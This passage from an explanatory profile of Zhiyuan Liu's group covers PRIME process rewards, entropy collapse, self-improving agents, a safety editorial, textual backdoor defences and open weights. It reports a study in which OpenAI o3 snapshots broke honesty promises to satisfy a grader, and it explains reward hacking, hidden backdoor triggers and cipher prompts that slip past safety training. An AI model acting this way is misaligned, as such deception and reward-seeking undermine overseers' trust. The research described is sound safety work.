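2. A program checks them. A mathematics answer gets 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if not, and a computer program gets the fraction of tests it passes.
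3. The method drops problems that turn out too easy or too hard.
4. The reward model and the baseline together give every token its log-ratio reward.
5. The reward model trains on the same answers, with the checker's results as labels.
6. The main model trains on a combination of token rewards and outcome reward.

The signal used in the last step, the advantage, measures how much better a choice turned out than the alternatives. For token t of answer i out of K it is

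$$A_t^i = \sum_{s \ge t} \gamma^{s-t}\left[r_\phi(y_s^i) - \bar r_\phi^{-i}\right] + r_o(y^i) - \bar r_o^{-i}$$

where r_φ is the token reward, r_o the checker's result, and each barred term an average over the other K − 1 answers. Here γ is a discount on later tokens. At the start the reward model and the baseline are identical, so every token reward is zero, and all the information in r_φ comes from answers checked during the run.

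Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 230,000 worked examples, then ran PRIME on about 150,000 problems. For comparison, they trained the same model with outcome rewards alone. The figures below are averages over five mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

| Model | Training steps | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 0 | 28.8 |
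| Outcome rewards only | 240 | 36.9 |
| PRIME | 240 | 41.0 |
| PRIME | 592 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | – | 34.6 |

PRIME reached the same training reward as the outcome-only run in 40% of the steps. Each step took longer (680 seconds instead of 531), so PRIME took about half the time overall. Alibaba's own tuned model is slightly ahead on MATH-500, one of the seven benchmarks on which PRIME surpasses it according to the abstract. Very low programming scores also pull down the Alibaba model's average, so the comparison is less clear-cut than the abstract's claim. However, Alibaba's model used more than ten times as many fine-tuning examples and a reward model of 72 billion parameters.

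The evidence on reward hacking comes from comparing a frozen reward model, trained in advance on 500,000 extra examples, with continually updated ones. The frozen model's accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones started high and fell as training went on, while that of the updated models rose. The paper describes this as "fundamentally mitigating reward hacking".

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that adding up imperfect process rewards also adds up their errors, so a model can profit from steps that wrongly score high. PURE, a competing method, takes the lowest step reward instead of the sum. Cui and colleagues describe their token rewards as reward shaping, a technique that speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. But this guarantee requires the extra rewards to cancel out over a whole answer. In PRIME they add up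 to r_φ(y), the reward model's own score for the answer, so a mistaken reward model could still change which behaviour is rewarded most.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to agents, treating each action as a step and learning from pairs of better and worse attempts. It describes PRIME as suitable only for tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome. This is a little too strict, because PRIME's programming reward is a fraction.

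### When a model stops exploring

When the PRIME team skipped the fine-tuning and started from the base model, scores rose very quickly but levelled off after about 50 steps. They suspected that the model's answers had become too alike. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, took up this problem, with Liu again among the authors. Entropy measures how undecided a model is about its next token:

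$$H = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right]$$

It is high when many continuations are about equally probable and zero when the model is certain of one. In runs with 11 open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero. The first 200 of 2,400 training steps used up 73% of the entropy lost over the run and brought 76% of the improvement. Across these runs a curve with two constants fitted the relation between test score R and entropy:

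$$R = -a e^{H} + b$$

Once entropy reaches zero, the score can't rise above b − a. Equal drops in entropy raise the score less as entropy gets lower. A fall from 1 to 0.5 raises it by 1.07a, and a fall from 0.5 to 0 by only 0.65a. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. The curve was the same for three training algorithms, including PRIME.

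The explanation lies in which tokens the training reinforces. To a first approximation, the entropy change in one update is

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta \, \mathrm{Cov}\left(\log \pi(a),\; \pi(a) A(a)\right)$$

where η is the learning rate and A(a) the advantage of choosing token a. If the model already favours a token and the token turns out well, the update makes it still more probable and the alternatives fade. Rewarding a rare token has the opposite effect. A handful of tokens do most of the damage. In the first training step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the top 0.02% had an average covariance of 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens.

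The usual remedies didn't help. A bonus for entropy either had little effect or made entropy explode, and the one setting that kept it stable didn't improve scores. A penalty for moving away from the frozen baseline model lowered them. Cui and colleagues therefore act only on the tokens with high covariance. Clip-Cov leaves a small random selection of these tokens out of each update, and KL-Cov penalises large changes in their probabilities. On seven mathematics benchmarks, KL-Cov raised the average score of the 7-billion-parameter model from 38.6% to 40.6% and that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 45.8% to 52.2%. The widely used training library verl now offers both methods, which are listed on the *Recipe* page of its manual.

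The formula is probably less general than its close fit suggests. The researchers note that other teams have seen entropy behave differently with different starting models or training data. They also argue that the ceiling comes from the loss of entropy rather than from an inherent limit of reinforcement learning, and the gains from KL-Cov support this. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages and proposes changing their weight instead. It also links the collapse to poor calibration, meaning the model's confidence no longer matches how often it is right. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists the covariance method as one of several approaches to entropy collapse, which still limits reasoning models.

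### Good scores and a model's aims

Cui and colleagues describe the UltraFeedback-trained model as well aligned with human values because it scored higher on questions about toxicity and ethics. They also write that they left out safety-oriented conversations and that the model might still behave badly under adversarial prompts. All the methods above improve something measurable, such as a judge's preference or the share of correct answers. These gains are worthwhile, but they are not evidence about the model's goals, because a model whose goal is to help and one whose goal is a high score will give the same answers as long as the scoring rewards help.

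In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI test whether a model is reward-seeking. They make two copies of the model and train each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. The documents set the grader against the leadership because a model that learned only what the grader likes might assume that everyone else likes it too. The researchers call the model reward-seeking if its behaviour follows the grader in both copies.

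They applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest and could finish a programming task only by breaking that promise. A late snapshot broke it 87% of the time with documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time with documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early snapshot were 40% and 24%. The team found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

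These results come from coding tasks, and the authors limit their claims to the situations they tested, but the results bear directly on PRIME's claim about reward hacking. PRIME keeps its reward model in agreement with the checker, which stops the main model from exploiting differences between the two. A reward-seeking model doesn't need such differences, because it aims at whatever the checker accepts, and a more accurate reward model only gives it a better target. Højmark and colleagues argue that training can't penalise this tendency as long as the model correctly predicts what the grader will reward.

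In mathematics the distinction may matter little, because an answer that matches the known solution is nearly always what the user wanted. It matters more in programming, because a program can pass every test and still not do what the user wanted. Højmark and colleagues tested only OpenAI models, so how far PRIME encourages reward-seeking is unknown. The PRIME team has published its models and data, so others could run the same test on the models, though one with 7 billion parameters may have learned too little about graders to show the effect.

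## Liu's views on AGI, risk and openness

Liu talks publicly much more about what AI will be able to do than about what could go wrong. Liu's longest discussion of the dangers is a 2024 journal editorial written with four co-authors. Liu doesn't appear to have given a date for AGI or the odds of a catastrophe.

### AI that makes AI

On June 12, 2026, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Liu said that AI making AI is the mark of the intelligence revolution, just as machines making machines was the height of the industrial revolution. The remark comes from a one-paragraph press summary, 华夏时报's *AI制造AI？* (2026), which may have left out any qualifications he made.

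The other panellists discussed whether self-improvement would work. Jun Zhu, a Tsinghua professor who founded the company Shengshu, argued that it needs new information from outside, such as feedback from the real world. Bo An of Nanyang Technological University thought it was possible, but unlikely to succeed in a closed environment while the AI is still weak. Fuli Luo, who leads Xiaomi's MiMo models, said the best models trail the best researchers mainly in proposing hypotheses and research taste.

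ModelBest produced a good test case that autumn with ForgeKernel, an agent that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations on a chip. In a livestream that began on October 30, ForgeKernel tried to beat FlashMLA, a kernel library by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It had one Nvidia chip, the mathematical definition of the operation and the limits of the hardware, but not DeepSeek's code. Its first correct version took 1,834 microseconds. After 22.5 hours and 42 rounds, it had cut the time to 472 microseconds, against 518 for FlashMLA, and no person had written any of the code. This account comes from 钛媒体's *中国人造出了那台“造AI的光刻机”吗？*, an admiring column of November 2026. The column adds that ForgeKernel led Huawei's public rankings for three of its chips, and that ModelBest has released the agent's code.

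Kernel writing suits this kind of automation because every attempt can be tested for correctness and timed, whereas there is no comparable way to score the choice of which model to build next. The test results and timings provide the outside information that Zhu asked for, much as the answer checker does in PRIME.

Yuxuan Li, ModelBest's chief scientist for "intelligent evolution", judges such work by which steps of AI development it covers, how large a share of the whole they make up, and how much they improve. The share matters a lot. If a kernel accounts for a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

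$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

times as fast. ForgeKernel's s is 518/472, or about 1.10. If the kernel took a fifth of the running time (an invented figure), the whole job would speed up by less than 2%.

ForgeTrain, an earlier project, covers a larger share because it is a training framework, the software that runs a whole training job. According to 钛媒体, AI wrote it from an empty folder in about two days, it outperformed a baseline that engineers had refined for years, and ModelBest has trained its MiniCPM models this way since May 2026. The project grew out of Liu's late 2024 proposal to build a "lithography machine" for large models, which would produce models as precisely as the chip industry prints circuits. In early 2025 ModelBest began to ask whether AI could build the machine.

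The founders' letter of August 2026, which Liu signed, goes further. In the text 智东西 printed, the founders write that the densing law's curve is accelerating because models now help to improve themselves. They expect this to lead to models that match or exceed human intelligence in the real world on less than 30 watts, roughly the power a brain uses. They also predict that general intelligence will divide into super, cloud and on-device intelligence, as computing has divided into supercomputers, cloud servers and personal devices. They expect most of the activity to be on devices, which together have over ten times the computing power of the cloud. This is a reasonable argument about where people will use AI, but a weaker one about where the most capable AI will come from, because nobody can easily pool billions of phones for one training run.

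The letter calls for on-device models that decide, act and learn by themselves. It mentions privacy as a benefit, since the data never leave the device, but doesn't discuss what could go wrong when models improve themselves or act alone. Neither Liu nor ModelBest seems to have addressed these risks elsewhere.

Liu has also argued recently that models should become general before they specialise. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, they told reporters that a model which first acquires common sense about the world can become a better expert later, 网易 reported. They gave the example of Anthropic's Claude, comparing it to a bright university student who then becomes a programmer, and said a model trained on code alone would not have got as far. Liu expects robotics to develop the same way over the next three to five years, but thinks it hasn't yet had its "ChatGPT moment".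 Robot developers can't get their data from the internet and have to collect it through interaction with the physical world.

### The 2024 editorial on safety

Liu has given talks on ten key challenges for large models, according to an undated notice on the developer site BestHub. A printed list of ten open problems from Liu's group includes safety and ethics, as well as theory, architecture and controllable generation.

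The editorial of May 2024 says much more. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote *亦正亦邪大模型* (roughly, "Large models, both good and evil") to introduce a special issue of a Chinese computing journal on large models and security. Liu is the last of the five authors, and how much of the text is Liu's own is unknown. The editorial traces the risks through the stages of a model's life and reviews possible remedies:

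| Stage | What goes wrong | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web text contains bias, errors and unchecked AI-written material | Cleaning the data; removing duplicates and private details |
| Pre-training | The model learns which words are probable, which need not be true | Better data; added noise that hides individual records |
| Alignment | Good preference data are scarce, and the model may learn the wrong goal | Human and AI feedback; written principles; feedback on each step |
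| Use | Deceptive prompts get past both the training and the filters | Better filters; looking up facts; steering the choice of words |

Some of the remedies have drawbacks. Detective novels and legal documents contain harmful material, but Hu and colleagues warn that a model trained without them may be worse at telling good from evil. They also cite a Berkeley analysis that gives two reasons why safety training fails. Its aims conflict with others, such as following instructions, and a model's abilities extend further than its safety training, so a request in a cipher or a rare language may get an answer that the same request in plain English would not.

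The editors define safety mainly as avoiding harmful and false output, and most of their remedies fit that definition. But they also cite the 2023 statement by AI scientists and executives that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They end with what they call "Hinton's question", after Geoffrey Hinton, who doubts that a less intelligent species can really control a more intelligent one. They don't answer it. They point to OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but dissolved the team that same month. The editors also cite a proof that every aligned model has some prompt that can break it, and they concede that researchers know very little about how large models acquire their abilities. They want developers to build safety first, as a foundation. For the longer term they imagine humans and AI systems adapting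 to each other's values, but they don't explain how this would work.

The same issue carries a paper on social effects by Chen, Liu and Sun, in *The Social Opportunities and Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models*. Huimin Chen chose the subject and wrote the text, while Liu and Sun helped to design and revise it. The paper describes four problems:

- cheap false or harmful information
- a shift of power towards the few organisations that can afford to train large models
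- unsettled questions of copyright, privacy and liability
- "ideological security", meaning that models trained mostly in English by American firms may carry political bias into China, or serve foreign propaganda

Chen and colleagues regard bans on ChatGPT as a stopgap. They prefer laws and ethical rules for the people who build and use models, along with risk tests and built-in constraints for the models. The four problems they discuss do not include loss of control over AI.

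Some Chinese scientists have been much blunter. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and signed both the extinction statement and an open letter calling for a pause in the largest training runs, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (February 2026), Yi Zeng argued that safety should come first. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, has warned of "existential risks" from models clever enough to deceive people. Tiejun Huang, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also signed the pause letter but later said that the right response was to build stronger defences, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* Liu co-signed an editorial that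 cites such warnings but doesn't seem to have issued one alone. This is weak evidence of Liu's private opinion, since, according to Logogram, Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting party guidelines in public, though they have considerable freedom where policy is unsettled.

### Hidden triggers and unfamiliar text

Liu's group had worked on narrower safety problems for years before the editorial. One was the textual backdoor, which an attacker creates by adding altered examples to a model's training data. The model then behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in its input, when it gives the answer the attacker wants. Ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

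In *ONION* (2021), Fanchao Qi, Liu and colleagues proposed a defence for people who have only the finished model and can't inspect its training data. A trigger is often a word that doesn't belong in the sentence. Their program uses GPT-2 to measure the sentence's perplexity, which is high when the wording is improbable, and then measures it again with each word removed in turn. The suspicion score of word i is

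$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where p₀ is the perplexity of the full sentence and p_i the perplexity without that word. If removing a word makes the sentence much more natural, the program deletes the word before the model sees it. The defence worked against five kinds of attack. But the group also showed in 2021 that a trigger can lie in a sentence's grammar, and then no single word stands out.

Ganqu Cui, Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who later built UltraFeedback and PRIME, compared attacks and defences more systematically in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022). They argued that an attacker who publishes a dataset poses a different problem from one who publishes a finished model, and that tests should also measure whether the altered examples look natural. For poisoned datasets they proposed CUBE, which trains a model on the suspect data and groups the examples by the model's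 internal representations of them. Poisoned examples tend to form their own cluster, so CUBE keeps only the largest cluster for each label and trains a new model on what remains.

The group also studied adversarial inputs, texts with small changes that a human reader would hardly notice but that make a model change its answer. OpenAttack (2021), whose first author is Guoyang Zeng, collects published attacks in one toolkit so that developers can test their models.

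Even without an attacker, a model can fail on data unlike its training data. For example, a classifier trained on product reviews may do badly on tweets. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023), Yuan, Liu and colleagues found that many earlier tests of this problem were too easy, and built a harder benchmark from 20 datasets covering five tasks. Five well-known methods for making models more robust did no better overall than ordinary fine-tuning. Small fine-tuned models beat large language models on data similar to their fine-tuning data, but large models did better on unfamiliar data when the prompt included a few examples. Neither kind of model handled the tasks really well.

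Most of this research concerns models that sort text into categories. The backdoor work is relevant to anyone who downloads a model from an unknown source, but the research doesn't give developers a way to find a hidden goal in an agent.

### Open weights and the Llama3-V affair

Liu made his best-known defence of open weights in response to a plagiarism case. In late May 2024, a small team that included two Stanford undergraduates released Llama3-V, a model for text and images. They said it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's GPT-4V and had cost under 500 dollars to train. Within days, users noticed that its structure and code were nearly the same as those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which ModelBest and Tsinghua had published shortly before.

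The most telling evidence was that Llama3-V could read ancient characters on bamboo slips in Tsinghua's collection, and made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. The MiniCPM team had trained its model to read them using scans that the team had labelled itself and never published. The two Stanford students apologised, and the Llama3-V team withdrew its model.

Liu responded in early June with a post on Zhihu, which the Chinese press quoted widely. Liu wrote that AI has advanced so fast because people around the world share algorithms, data and models, so each team can start from the best existing work. MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 used Meta's Llama 3 as its language model. Liu argued that this sharing depends on respect for licences and for other people's contributions, which the Llama3-V team had seriously damaged. But Liu said the students were young and could still put things right.

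Chen and colleagues worry about power concentrating in a few organisations. This worry also supports openness, although they don't make that argument themselves. Open weights give universities and small firms a capable model that they couldn't afford to train. They also let outsiders examine a model, which is how the copying was discovered.

The newsletter ChinaTalk notes that a major point of disagreement in AI safety is whether developers should publish their most capable models. The main objection to publishing them is that nobody can recall the weights afterwards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block an account or fix a fault for every user at once. Once the weights are public, anyone can keep a copy, and further training can remove the model's safeguards.

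The Llama3-V affair illustrates the problem. The team was caught because it published its copy and wanted credit for it. Someone using the same weights in private to write fraudulent messages would have had no reason to publish or seek credit, and ModelBest could not have stopped them. Liu's post dealt with credit and trust between developers, and Liu doesn't appear to have answered the objection about recall. The benefits of releasing a phone-sized model in 2024 very probably outweighed the danger, but that judgement gets harder as small models become more capable.

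### Small models and dangerous abilities

If the densing law holds, it should apply to harmful abilities as well as useful ones. Xiao and colleagues don't discuss this, so what follows is an inference from their trend. If an ability needs N parameters today and a device can run n, the wait in months is

$$t = 3.5 \times \log_2 \frac{N}{n}$$

An ability that needs a trillion parameters now would fit on a phone that can run 4 billion in about 28 months. After that, neither monitoring by cloud providers nor limits on access to data centres would reach everyone who has the ability. Withholding the weights of one large model would therefore delay the ability's spread, but wouldn't keep it scarce permanently.

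The exact figure is doubtful because the law comes from five public tests, none of which measures a dangerous ability. Small models also remain poor at recalling obscure facts, so abilities that depend on specialist knowledge should spread more slowly, unless the model can look things up. Abilities that depend mostly on reasoning and programming, such as finding flaws in software, should spread faster. A criminal can already run a large open model on a rented server, so being able to run one on a phone matters less than the falling cost and the lack of monitoring.

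Despite its title, a paper of November 2026 doesn't settle the matter. Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Condensing Law of Security Information*, cite the densing law but study how well models detect attacks. (Tianyu Cui is not the Ganqu Cui of PRIME, and Liu is not an author.) They argue that a large model is so good at guessing what an input was meant to say that it mentally corrects the very oddity that gives an attack away. They write the usable security information as

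$$U(N) = K(N) \times R(N)$$

where K is the model's knowledge of the world, which grows with size, and R is the share of the warning signal that survives inside the model, which shrinks. The product is then greatest at some middling size.

In a family of models trained on the same data, the internal representations of normal and malicious web requests did move closer together as the models grew. Among 12 current models, scores on a security benchmark peaked at a medium size. But the evidence is thin. Tan and colleagues themselves call the product an assumption, and the 12 models come from different developers and differ in much more than size. Two groups of representations can also move closer together and still be easy to tell apart.

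If the result holds up, it would be mildly good news for defence, because a model small enough to run on a phone or router might detect attacks well. It is not evidence about whether the same model could carry out an attack.
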